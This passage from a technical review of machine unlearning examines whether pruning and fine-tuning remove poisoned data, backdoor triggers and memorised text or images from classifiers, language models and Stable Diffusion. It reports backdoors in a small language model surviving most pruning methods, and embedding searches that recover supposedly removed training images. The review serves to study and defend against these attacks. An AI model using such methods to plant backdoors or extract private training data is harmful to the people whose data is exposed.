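Gaussian poison is the closest of these to an ordinary deletion request, because it leaves the labels correct and hides something specific to each example. The tester adds different random noise to each of 750 images, keeps a copy of the noise, and trains the network on the noisy versions. To see whether the network still depends on the noise, the tester takes the clean version of each image and calculates

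score = (g · ξ) / (ε × ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the noise added to that image and ε is its standard deviation. The gradient g describes how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and ‖g‖ is its length. The dot product g · ξ measures how closely the gradient lines up with the noise.

If the network never trained on the noise, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise shifts the mean by some amount μ. A tester who accepts false alarms on 1% of unrelated noise sets the cut-off at 2.33 and detects this share of the poisoned images:

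share detected = 1 − Φ(2.33 − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Perfect unlearning would bring the share down to 1%.

In one experiment, the shift was 0.346 before unlearning, which gives a detection rate of 2.4%. After further training on the clean data with noise added to the updates, the shift was 0.234 and the detection rate 1.8%. These rates are low, and the test reveals little about any single image. But with 750 images, chance alone would typically move the mean by only about 0.04, so the network clearly still depended on the poison noise. A standard membership inference attack missed this, and at the same false alarm rate it hardly beat chance even before unlearning.

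SSD also failed to remove the Gaussian poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues increased the number of weights it changed until the network's accuracy began to fall, and the test still detected a substantial part of the forget set. Their settings are hard to compare with earlier ones because higher values on their scale select more weights, whereas a higher α in the original rule selects fewer.

The targeted poison also remained, though this test is less reliable because the attack worked on only about 30% of the chosen test images. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the forget set, removed some of the poison from ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

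For indiscriminate poison, the results depended heavily on the method. With 1,250 poisoned images, accuracy was 69.6%. Ten more passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained network, but retraining only the last three layers lowered it to 43.3%. The comparison did not include SSD.

### Why the two results are compatible

Pawelczyk and colleagues explain their disagreement with Goel and colleagues by saying their own attacks are "more adversarial in nature". This explanation fits the targeted attack, which optimises the poison for one test image, but not the Gaussian poison, which is random noise.

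They also suggest two reasons why unlearning methods in general fail on poison. In experiments with simple linear models, they found that poison moves the weights further than ordinary data does, and moves them in directions that training on clean data hardly corrects. The second reason can't explain SSD's failure, because SSD calculates importances from the poisoned images themselves and does no further training on clean ones.

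A better explanation may be that all the poisoned images in a backdoor attack share a feature, the same white pixels in the same corner, while each image with Gaussian poison has its own noise. Pawelczyk and colleagues didn't test SSD on a backdoor, so both results can be right. The targeted attack is harder to explain this way because its images look different from one another, although the attacker designs them to push the weights in a common direction.

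Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested this explanation more directly. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images in one of three ways: adding a trigger, swapping labels between two classes, or giving random images random wrong labels. They use "regularity" to mean how much the corrupted examples resemble one another, which is high for the trigger, intermediate for the swapped classes and low for the random mislabels. Their version of the confusion test avoids the problem with the earlier one by mislabelling only about a tenth of the two classes, so the correct labels still teach the network the difference.

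They used Potion instead of plain SSD. It did well on the trigger and failed on the less regular kinds of corruption. The following figures are averages over all three kinds, with between 10% and 100% of the bad data known:

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the known bad data | 53.6% | 90.5% |
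| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Schoepf and colleagues attribute Potion's failures to the locality assumption. Images with a trigger can all depend on the same few neurons, but random mislabels have nothing in common, so the network is unlikely to store them in the same place. This is still a hypothesis, because they measured accuracy rather than where the network stores each label, but it fits SSD's results outside poisoning. They call removing a whole class a high-regularity task and removing random images a low-regularity one. SSD removed the rocket class well but had no detectable effect on single records of colours and shapes.

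If this is right, the successes at removing backdoors offer little reassurance to someone who wants one record deleted. The network learns a backdoor as a general rule that it applies to images it has never seen, but it has to memorise each random mislabel separately.

### Methods that do not search for the right weights

Schoepf and colleagues' method, REM, adds new neurons to the network instead of looking for the ones that hold the bad data. It first makes the original network forget the known bad examples, which also lowers accuracy. It then trains on all the data again, but sends the known bad examples through the same group of new neurons, so that these neurons learn the corruption while the original network recovers its accuracy. Finally, it deletes the new neurons. Unlike SSD and Potion, REM needs the training data and further training.

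Mozafari and colleagues instead look for a direction in which to move the weights. They train the corrupted network briefly on more corrupted examples, which makes the problem worse, and then move the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − a × (weights after the extra training − old weights)

The constant a sets the size of the step. On pretrained networks, the method removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy and recovered 69% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Moving the weights in a random direction did not help. On networks trained from scratch, the method recovered only 35%. The method's success suggests a correction can work even if it isn't confined to a few weights. But the aim was to restore accuracy on new images, which does not require the network to forget the wrong label of any particular training image.

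When the developer knows all the bad data, further training on the rest can also help. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a ResNet18 trained with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels. ℓ1-sparsity achieved the best balance between forgetting and accuracy. It continues training while penalising the total size of the weights, which shrinks many of them towards zero.

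## Pruning weights in classifiers and language models

The ℓ1-sparsity method, which did best on flipped labels, came from research on pruning. To prune a network, a developer sets some of its weights to zero, or removes whole neurons by setting all their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. A neuron combines its inputs into one number, its activation, and passes it to the next layer.

Developers usually prune a network to make it smaller and faster. One-shot magnitude pruning, the method that takes the least compute, removes the weights closest to zero. These tend to contribute least, so the network should behave much as it did before. Pruning for forgetting instead removes the weights that the forget set depends on, even if they are large. The two can have very different effects. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in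 ResNet-18 by poisoning 10% of its training data. After magnitude pruning alone, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time, however many weights they removed.

Pruning for size can give a developer more to delete. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) points out that a pruned network consists of its remaining weights and a mask recording which weights the developer kept. If the developer used someone's data to choose the mask, a deletion request has to cover the mask too. Jia and colleagues found signs of this problem with iterative pruning, which depends heavily on the training data because it alternates between pruning and retraining. Iterative pruning did not make later unlearning easier, and the results got worse as the network became sparser.

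### Pruning first, then unlearning

Jia and colleagues argue that a network with fewer weights is easier to unlearn from. Suppose a developer removes one example by gradient ascent from a network with mask m. The distance between the resulting weights and those of the retrained network is then at most of the order of

η² × t × ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ × σ(m)

Here η is the learning rate and t the number of training steps. The third factor is how far the remaining weights moved during training, and σ(m) is the largest curvature of the loss among those weights. Removing weights can only shrink the last two factors, so the bound falls as the network gets sparser.

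This argument is limited because a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the derivation covers only gradient ascent on a single example. It also measures distance between weights, which poorly predicts whether two networks behave alike.

In experiments by Jia and colleagues, pruning helped most when the network had to forget a whole class. They removed 95% of ResNet-18's weights by magnitude and then trained the network briefly on the retain set. It still classified 26% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class correctly, compared with 77% for an unpruned network given the same training and zero for a fully retrained one. When the forget set was a random tenth of the data, pruning helped much less, narrowing the gap in forget-set accuracy between brief training and full retraining from 1.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

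### The L1 penalty

ℓ1-sparsity, or L1-sparse unlearning, combines the two steps. The developer continues training on the retain set and minimises

loss on the retain set + γ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights)

Each training step then becomes

new weight = old weight − η × (gradient on the retain set + γ × sign of the weight)

The penalty pushes every weight towards zero by the same amount, whatever its size. The gradient on the retain set counteracts this push for weights that are useful for that set, so weights that were useful only for the forget set shrink. The method therefore doesn't need the forget set or a separate score, and the same training that shrinks some weights repairs others. It isn't strictly pruning, because it doesn't force any weight to be exactly zero.

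The best version began with a strong penalty and weakened it steadily, which left the later steps to recover accuracy. Jia and colleagues tested it on a random tenth of CIFAR-10:

| | Retrained | L1-sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy on the retain set | 100% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy on new test images | 94.4% | 91.3% |
| Forget-set images that the attack labels as unseen | 13.1% | 12.7% |
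| Minutes | 42.2 | 2.5 |

The two networks have almost the same accuracy on the forget set. The retrained network does about as well on these images as on new ones, as expected, because they were chosen at random and it never trained on them. The L1-sparse network does 3.4 points better on the forget set than on new images, which suggests that it still benefits from having trained on them. Its accuracy on the forget set matches the retrained network's largely because it has become worse at classifying images in general.

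The membership inference attack adds little evidence. It applies one rule to all images and labels about 87% of the forget set as training data even for the retrained network, which never saw those images. Hayes and colleagues used a separate rule for each image and found that the L1-sparse method increased privacy leakage for more than half of the retained images.

### Neuron masking

Despite its name, the neuron masking method that Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Forget*, proposed does not switch neurons off. It learns a small change to the weights, the "mask gradient", and subtracts it over several rounds. The developer supplies the forget set, some examples that the network never trained on, and a small sample of the retain set. In each round an optimiser looks for changes that minimise

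distance + λ × (sum over the weights of ω × |change|)

The distance measures how much the network's predicted probabilities on the forget set differ from its predictions on unseen examples. For each weight, ω is the average size of the gradient on the retain sample, so the penalty is larger for changing weights that matter more for the retain data. Jia and colleagues penalise the size of the weights, whereas this method penalises the size of the change. The penalty is the only protection for the retain set, since no repair step follows.

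Liu and colleagues tested neuron masking with an attack trained on the outputs of a shadow model, a second network whose training data they knew. Before unlearning, the attack labelled 167 of 200 random CIFAR-10 images as training data. They define the forgetting rate as the net number of images that switch to "unseen" after unlearning, divided by 167. Neuron masking scored 88.6% and retraining scored 85.3%. Neuron masking took 16 seconds to unlearn a set of out-of-place pictures mixed into CIFAR-10, while retraining took 18 minutes.

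They count a rate higher than the retrained network's as a success, but if the retrained network is the reference, a higher rate means over-forgetting. The test also measures nearly the same thing the method optimises. Neuron masking adjusts the network's outputs until they resemble its outputs on unseen data, and the attack uses only those outputs. A good score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but it is little evidence of what information remains in the weights.

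### Removing abilities from language models

Language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In most current models, each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block of neurons, which then processes each position separately.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, prune individual neurons. The developer supplies one dataset that represents the ability to remove, such as computer code, and another that represents what the model should keep. Each neuron gets the score

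score = (average |activation| on the forget data) / (average |activation| on the retain data + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.9 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 9. SSD uses a similar ratio of squared gradients, but activations are cheaper because the developer only has to run text through the model. Pochinkov and Schoots removed the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated this up to 50 times. They recalculated because other parts of a model can take over the work of the removed ones. The method has no repair step.

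In a 6.7-billion-weight version of OPT, a language model from Meta, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Milder pruning lowered accuracy on code by 35% and on general text by 5%. Removing toxic language did much less damage to general performance. Pruning 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama 2, another Meta model, reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

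These results show that some neurons matter much more for code than for other text, but not that pruning them removes the influence of particular documents, because a model can lose the ability to write code for many reasons. Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to remove abilities rather than hide them, but did not test how quickly the model would regain them with further training.

### Removing verbatim text

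Researchers have also pruned image generators to stop them copying training pictures. For text, *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods that remove neurons with six that remove individual weights. BalancedSubnet, the best of the paper's own methods, learns which weights to remove instead of scoring them from activations or gradients.

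The developer supplies passages that the model repeats word for word and a sample of other text. BalancedSubnet starts by giving every weight a random score. In each step it temporarily sets the highest-scoring weights in each layer to zero, runs the model on both kinds of text, and adjusts the scores to lower

w × (loss on other text) − (1 − w) × (loss on memorised text)

Here w sets how much the other text counts. The weights do not change during this search. A weight's score rises if removing it makes the model worse at the memorised passages without making it worse at the other text. After a few passes through the data, the developer permanently removes the weights that score highest. An earlier version, Subnet, lacks the term for other text.

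Sakarvadia and colleagues tested the methods on two sizes of Pythia, an openly available model, using 505 known passages for each. They used perplexity to measure how much the methods harmed the models' performance. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Removes | Passages repeated, 2.8 billion weights | Perplexity | Passages repeated, 6.9 billion weights | Perplexity |
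|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Activations | Neurons | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Greedy | Weights | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Subnet | Weights | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

BalancedSubnet offers the best balance between reducing repeated passages and keeping perplexity low. On the smaller model, it took 89 seconds, cut the number of repeated passages from 270 to 46 and raised perplexity by 5%. On the larger model, it took 233 seconds and cut the number from 451 to 33, but raised perplexity by 17%.

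Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that removing weights works better than removing neurons because it is more precise. The table only partly supports this. On the smaller model, Subnet removes weights and still does worse than the activation-based method, which removes neurons. BalancedSubnet differs from Subnet in having a term that protects other text, which none of the neuron methods had. A neuron method with such a term might do as well as BalancedSubnet.

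### Later tests on new passages

The percentages for Pythia include the passages that BalancedSubnet used to choose which weights to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested the method on passages it had not used. They applied it to OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, using about 500 memorised passages from the model's training data, then measured repetition on about 500 others from the same source and on a separate set of historical quotations.

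| Method | Other passages repeated | Quotations repeated | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Removing low-curvature directions | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

This confirms that BalancedSubnet suppresses repetition even of passages that were not chosen for removal. A company that wants less copying overall would welcome this, but someone handling a deletion request would consider it over-forgetting. It also suggests that the removed weights are part of a wider mechanism for reciting text, rather than storing only the chosen passages. That mechanism can't account for all recitation, since the model still repeated most of the quotations.

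The edited model also mostly produced nonsense when given the start of a memorised passage, and sometimes did so when given ordinary text. A retrained model would continue with plausible text. The nonsense could therefore reveal which passages the developer tried to remove.

Merullo and colleagues propose removing combinations of weights instead of single weights. They look for directions in which changing the weights hardly affects the loss, averaged over a large sample of text. A memorised passage depends strongly on certain directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so each looks unimportant on average, while directions that many texts share stay important. Unlike SSD, the method needs no forget set, though they used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

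Their method impaired abilities that perplexity does not measure. The edited model kept only 66% to 74% of its original score on mathematics and 74% to 86% on factual questions answered from memory. Its logical reasoning hardly changed. On Pythia, Sakarvadia and colleagues measured only perplexity, so they could have missed similar losses.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) prune whole attention heads, also without a forget set. They attach a switch to each head and train the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on a standard collection of text. On GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, this turned off 729 of 1,200 heads and cut the number of passages the model repeated after a 32-token prompt from 5,540 to 473. Across three models and two text collections, repetition fell by 44% to 94%.

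Perplexity on GPT-2-XL even improved, from 10.1 to 9.2. But they measured it on new text from the collection they had used to set the switches, so part of the improvement may reflect a better fit to that kind of text. They don't report how the pruned model did on the other collection. When they removed the same number of heads at random, the model repeated slightly fewer passages, but perplexity rose to 147. A badly damaged model can't recite anything, so a fall in repetition means little unless the damage is also measured.

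### Is memorised text in a few places?

Selective pruning provides some evidence for the locality assumption, since removing a small share of neurons can harm one ability much more than others. BalancedSubnet did little damage to the smaller Pythia model, which also supports the assumption. But it removed roughly 2% to 10% of the weights in the Pythia models. Even 2% of the smaller model is 56 million weights, which is a lot to remove for 505 short passages.

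How well pruning works also depends on the text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) compares artificial strings inserted into the training data with natural text repeated there. Removing the neurons that seemed responsible for memorizing the text raised the loss on both kinds, so the search for those neurons had partly succeeded, but it damaged the model more when the text was natural. Natural text resembles the rest of what the model has learned and probably shares weights with it. Most deletion requests would concern natural text.

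SSD removed backdoor triggers in images using few examples, apparently because a few weights were responsible. But in a small four-layer language model, Sakarvadia and colleagues found that ten of their eleven pruning methods left a backdoor working at least 93% of the time, even with the best settings they found. Only BalancedSubnet removed it, and perplexity rose from 63 to 72. The methods that remove neurons easily removed randomly altered passages from the same kind of model. So even when examples share a trigger, a simple score may not find the right weights.

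Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that memorisation is spread across attention heads, because they pruned different sets of heads with the two text collections and pruning either set reduced repetition. They pruned 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads with one collection and 558 with the other, so the two sets must share at least 87 heads, and would share about 339 if chosen at random. The shared heads could account for much of the effect, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds.

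Stronger evidence against relying on locality comes from an experiment described in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025). Unlearning worked equally well whether researchers modified randomly selected regions of a language model or regions that a search had identified. Successful suppression therefore can't show that a method found where the model stores the information. The result also doesn't prove that the information is everywhere, because training can suppress an answer by changing weights far from where the model stores it.

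*LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing two methods for locating information in a model's weights shows only whether they agree, and both may be wrong. It therefore provides test models in which researchers put the information into chosen weights, so they know where it is.

Locality may also vary between models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) changes only the model, keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods tested, models that keep different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they should retain. Pochinkov and Schoots had noticed something similar. In OPT, which was trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) in its feed-forward layers, the feed-forward neurons were much more specialised for code than the attention neurons. In Pythia, which was trained without dropout, the two types of neuron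 were almost equally specialised.

### Known prompts

In their tests on verbatim text, Sakarvadia and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro all judge the result by whether the model still completes a known prompt when it always chooses the most probable next token.

A model can fail this exact-match test while retaining nearly all of a passage. Suppose that pruning moves one word of a 50-token continuation from first to second place in the model's ranking. The output diverges from the passage at that word, so the passage counts as forgotten, but a user who typed the missing word might get the rest. Merullo and colleagues therefore also counted continuations that matched by at least 75%. After BalancedSubnet, the model still repeated 79% of the quotations by this looser measure, compared with 60% by exact match.

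Prompt length can also affect how much memorised text a pruned model repeats. After Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro pruned GPT-2-XL, it repeated 6% of the memorised passages when given 16-token prompts, 9% with 32 tokens and 23% with 50. The two Pythia models showed no such trend. The researchers did not try prompts longer than 50 tokens or let the model choose less probable tokens, and they warn that lower repetition does not guarantee privacy.

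They also measured the gap between the model's scores for its two highest-ranked tokens. Before pruning, the gap averaged 7.7 on memorised passages and 2.0 on other text. After pruning, the averages were 3.9 and 1.8, so the gap was still about twice as large on the memorised passages. Some of that difference may arise because those passages are easier to predict anyway.

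## Pruning memorised images out of image generators

Tests of pruned language models mostly use prompts the tester already knows. With image generators, researchers have also searched for other inputs that might bring a pruned image back. On Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, they recovered most of the images that two pruning methods had seemed to remove.

### From a prompt to an image

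Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to make images by learning to remove noise. In training, a program mixes an image with random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The constant a sets how much of the image remains. The network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared distance between its prediction and the true noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over 50 steps.

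The prompt steers this process. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into an embedding, which in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a block of 59,136 numbers. The embedding enters the main network through its cross-attention layers, each of which calculates

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

The queries Q come from the unfinished image, and the keys K and values V come from the embedding (d is a fixed scaling number). The queries and keys determine how much information each part of the image receives from each part of the prompt, and the values contain that information.

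At every step the program predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction = empty + s × (prompted − empty)

Setting the guidance scale s to 7.5, a common choice, gives the prompt a strong influence. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, point out that the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt is unusually large for memorised prompts, so it can outweigh everything else.

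Normally, an image generator produces different images from different starting noise. In verbatim memorisation, the model produces an almost pixel-perfect copy of one training image whatever noise it starts from. In template memorisation, it copies only part of an image, such as the outline of a phone case, and varies the rest. Most studies test early versions of Stable Diffusion on the same 500 memorised prompts, 112 of which are verbatim cases and 388 template cases. They compare each generated image with the training image using a network built to detect copies, and usually count a similarity above 0.7 as a copy.

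### NeMo

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) introduced NeMo, a method for locating the neurons responsible for each memorised prompt. It searches only the cross-attention value layers in the first half and middle of the network, because switching off those layers had reduced copying the most.

To check quickly during the search whether the model is still copying, NeMo runs only the first denoising step from several different starting noises and compares the changes the model makes. If these changes are similar, the model is heading for the same image each time. The cut-off is a similarity of 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

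NeMo then calculates how unusual each neuron's activation is:

z = (activation on this prompt − average on ordinary prompts) / standard deviation on ordinary prompts

A neuron whose activation averages 0.2 on ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and reaches 0.6 on the memorised prompt has a z-score of 8. NeMo switches off every neuron with a z-score above 5 or below −5. If the model still copies the image, NeMo lowers the threshold by 0.25 and repeats the process, each time also switching off the most active neurons in each layer.

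The first stage lists too many neurons, so NeMo switches them back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. If the model does not resume copying, NeMo removes those neurons from the list. For verbatim prompts, this second stage cut the typical number of neurons from 26.5 to 4.

With those neurons off, typical similarity to the training image fell from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. For 28 prompts, NeMo needed to switch off only one neuron. Two neurons, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

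Hintersdorf and colleagues describe single neurons as responsible for memorising particular images, which would strongly support the locality assumption. But they also caution that these neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out. If so, NeMo cuts the connection between a prompt and an image that may still be in the weights.

### The Wanda-based method

Chavhan and colleagues adapted Wanda, a method for making language models smaller. They prune single weights in the second layer of the network's feed-forward blocks. Each weight gets the score

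score = |weight| × ‖activations of the neuron that feeds it‖

where the second factor is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. If a neuron has activations of 3 and 4 on two memorised prompts, this factor is 5, and a weight of 0.5 scores 2.5. The method calculates the same score with an empty prompt. It prunes a weight if the score is in the top 1% for its row of the weight matrix and is higher than with the empty prompt. It repeats the search over the first few denoising steps and sets every weight it finds to zero.

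Chavhan and colleagues made ten pruned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5, using a different set of ten memorised prompts for each. All ten versions copied less when tested on the other memorised prompts, and their general image quality stayed close to the original model's. The pruned weights were also largely the same across versions, which Chavhan and colleagues take as evidence that memorised images share a small region of the network.

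The comparison with an empty prompt makes that conclusion doubtful. The weight is the same in both scores, so the comparison only checks whether the neuron is more active with the memorised prompts than with no text. Many neurons may respond that way to any prompt, and ten searches would then find the same weights for reasons that have little to do with memorisation.

In a separate test, the researchers trained the model further on a small image set in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An extraction attack, which generates many images per prompt and looks for groups of near-identical images, found eight of the 100 before pruning and none afterwards. The attack used text prompts, so it could not find images that the model would produce only from other kinds of input.

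### Searching for other inputs

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, carried out that missing test. All five of NeMo's original authors took part. Their method, DORI, leaves the pruned model's weights alone and adjusts the embedding instead:

new embedding = old embedding − η × (gradient of the loss for the embedding)

The loss is the ordinary training loss on the memorised image, so the tester must already have that image. The search starts from the embedding of the original prompt and takes 50 steps, with fresh noise at each one. The tester then generates ten images from the resulting embedding and counts the training image as reproduced if at least one is a copy.

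| Images and model | Reproduced with original prompts | Reproduced with optimised embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, v1.4 after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, v1.4 after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, v1.4 unpruned | 0% | 0% |
| Memorised, v2.0 after NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Memorised, v2.0 after Wanda | 0% | 53% |

NeMo's protection is very weak. A single step away from the original embedding recovered 73% of the images. After pruning with Wanda, one step recovered 2% and 25 steps recovered 49%.

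Stronger pruning either left the memorised images recoverable or made image quality much worse. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo five times, each time searching for new embeddings and switching off the neurons found with them. A further search still recovered 99% of the images. Raising the share of weights that Wanda pruned from 1% to 10% cut recovery to 1%, but it raised FID, a measure of image quality on which lower is better, from 16.9 to 37.3. Quality dropped especially sharply for images generated from reworded versions of the memorised prompts.

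### Could the search have created the images?

An embedding has 59,136 numbers, while the compressed image that Stable Diffusion works on has only 16,384. A long enough search can therefore write an image into the embedding, so that the model reproduces the image without having memorised it. With 1,000 search steps, Kowalczuk and colleagues could make the model reproduce all 100 of the arbitrary photographs they tried.

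The test therefore depends on how quickly an image comes back. Average similarity for arbitrary photographs passed 0.7 only after about 500 steps, ten times the number used in the test. Even images the model had generated from ordinary prompts took about 200 steps, so the memorised images probably did not return quickly just because they were easy for the model to generate.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried limiting the embedding's length. Real text can produce lengths between about 220 and 280. When they kept the length below 220, memorised images still returned within 50 steps even after pruning, while other images took 10,000 steps.

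The figure of 500 steps overstates the gap, because it is based on average similarity, whereas the main results count the best of ten images. A fuller comparison using the best of ten found that 2% of non-memorised images were reproduced after 50 steps, 8% after 100 and 25% after 150. At 50 steps, the difference from 99% or 72% is still far too large to be an artefact of the method. But the evidence against NeMo is stronger than the evidence against Wanda, because typical similarity reached 0.91 after NeMo and only 0.76, just above the cut-off, after Wanda.

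Template memorisation is harder to score because the model copies only part of the image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues compared just the foregrounds, optimised embeddings reproduced 35% of them after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, versus 7% for non-memorised images.

### Three arguments against locality

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude from the embeddings, activations and weights that memorisation is not local at all. This is a stronger claim than saying that two pruning methods fail.

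In one experiment, 100 searches for a single memorised image started from random embeddings. All 100 succeeded, and the final embeddings were further apart than the starting points. Searches that started from 100 unrelated prompts also succeeded. A method that stops one prompt from producing the image therefore leaves many other inputs that still can. But these results don't show where the image is stored, because many inputs could produce it through the same few weights.

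They then compared the activations that these 100 embeddings produced in the layers that NeMo and Wanda examine. The activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts belonging to different memorised images. This is unsurprising for NeMo, because a value layer multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix, so embeddings that are far apart will usually produce distant activations wherever the image is stored.

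Their measurements in the rest of the network are more informative and partly weaken the argument. In layers that process the image itself, activations differed much more between different images than between embeddings for the same image, especially deeper in the network. The separate routes seem to converge there to some extent. Kowalczuk and colleagues expected this, since different images should produce different activations, and they stress that the activations for a single image still vary a lot. But a shared store further along remains possible.

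The last argument is that the pruning methods choose different weights depending on the embedding. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the overlap between two embeddings that produce the same image by dividing the number of weights selected for both by the number selected for either. With Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer but the first, where it was about 0.6. But NeMo selected no weights in three of the seven layers, which the calculation counts as perfect agreement. For both methods, the overlap was about the same as between prompts for different images.

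This is good evidence that neither method finds a fixed set of weights belonging to an image. Such a set may still exist, since both methods could be wrong, as *LACUNA* warns about such comparisons. The 10% pruning result is perhaps more informative, because it suggests that removing the images means removing many weights the model also needs to generate ordinary images.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (November 2026) made the opposite claim in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*. For each cross-attention head, they measured how much the prompt changes where the head attends. Memorised prompts had an unusually strong effect on a few heads in the first four of 16 layers. Weakening the prompt's influence on three heads in each of those layers cut average similarity on Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 0.51 to 0.16. Doing the same in all 12 later layers cut it only to 0.22 and made the images match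 their prompts less well.

The two findings are compatible if those heads are part of the route from the prompt to the image. Lian and colleagues change activations during generation, not weights, and their main tests use the known prompts rather than optimised embeddings. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace the route further back and find that the parts of the embedding for the prompt's words contribute little to copying. Most of the effect comes from the padding that fills the unused places, which largely duplicates the marker for the end of the text. So a small part of the system may control whether a known prompt triggers copying, even if the image is stored across many weights.

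### Adversarial fine-tuning

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose adversarial fine-tuning, which changes all the network's weights and trains against the same kind of search that defeated pruning. It first uses a pruned model to generate substitutes for each memorised image, with similar content but different details. In each pass, it searches for an embedding that reproduces the memorised image, starting alternately from the original prompt and from random numbers. It then trains the model to produce a substitute from that embedding, while training on ordinary images to preserve quality:

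loss = (noise error on a substitute, given the optimised embedding) + (noise error on an ordinary image, given its own prompt)

Each pass searches again for embeddings that reproduce the memorised images, because some may still work after others have been blocked. After five passes, optimised embeddings reproduced 2% of the verbatim images on v1.4 and 6% on v2.0. For template memorisation, the foreground figure was 7%, the same as for non-memorised images. The whole procedure takes two to two and a half hours for 112 images on one graphics processor.

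Other fine-tuning methods did worse. ESD and Concept Ablation, which developers use to remove broad concepts such as nudity or an artist's style, left 98% and 97% of the images recoverable. SISS, which trains the model away from one image, left 39% recoverable. About eight of those 39 percentage points came from nine images for which Kowalczuk and colleagues could not assemble the examples that SISS needs.

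The method seems to protect well against searches about as strong as those used in its fine-tuning, and less well against stronger ones. When Kowalczuk and colleagues doubled the search to 100 steps and started from random embeddings, they recovered 29% of the images. This fell to 5% when they also used 100-step searches during fine-tuning. For comparison, 100 steps from a different starting point recovered 8% of non-memorised images.

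Fine-tuning may also remove too much. A 50-step search typically brought non-memorised images to a similarity of 0.48, but the fine-tuned model reached only 0.36 on the images it had been trained to avoid. If a retrained model treated those images like any others it had not memorised, the search should reach about the same similarity for both. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not compare their result with a retrained model, and the two sets contain different images, so the gap is only weak evidence of over-forgetting.

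Image quality improved slightly as measured by FID, from 14.4 to 13.6, but the fine-tuned generator scored below both the original and the NeMo-pruned one on a model that predicts which images people prefer. Another pass of training on 80,000 ordinary images recovered most of this loss, and the copying rate stayed at 3%.

Kowalczuk and colleagues see the success of changing every weight as further evidence against locality. They add that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, did not remove the images. This is weak evidence about whether the images are stored in a few places. LoRA limits how complex the change to each layer can be, but it can still change every weight in the layer, and they applied it to all the fully connected layers and, in a second version, to the convolutional layers as well.

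### People who can only type

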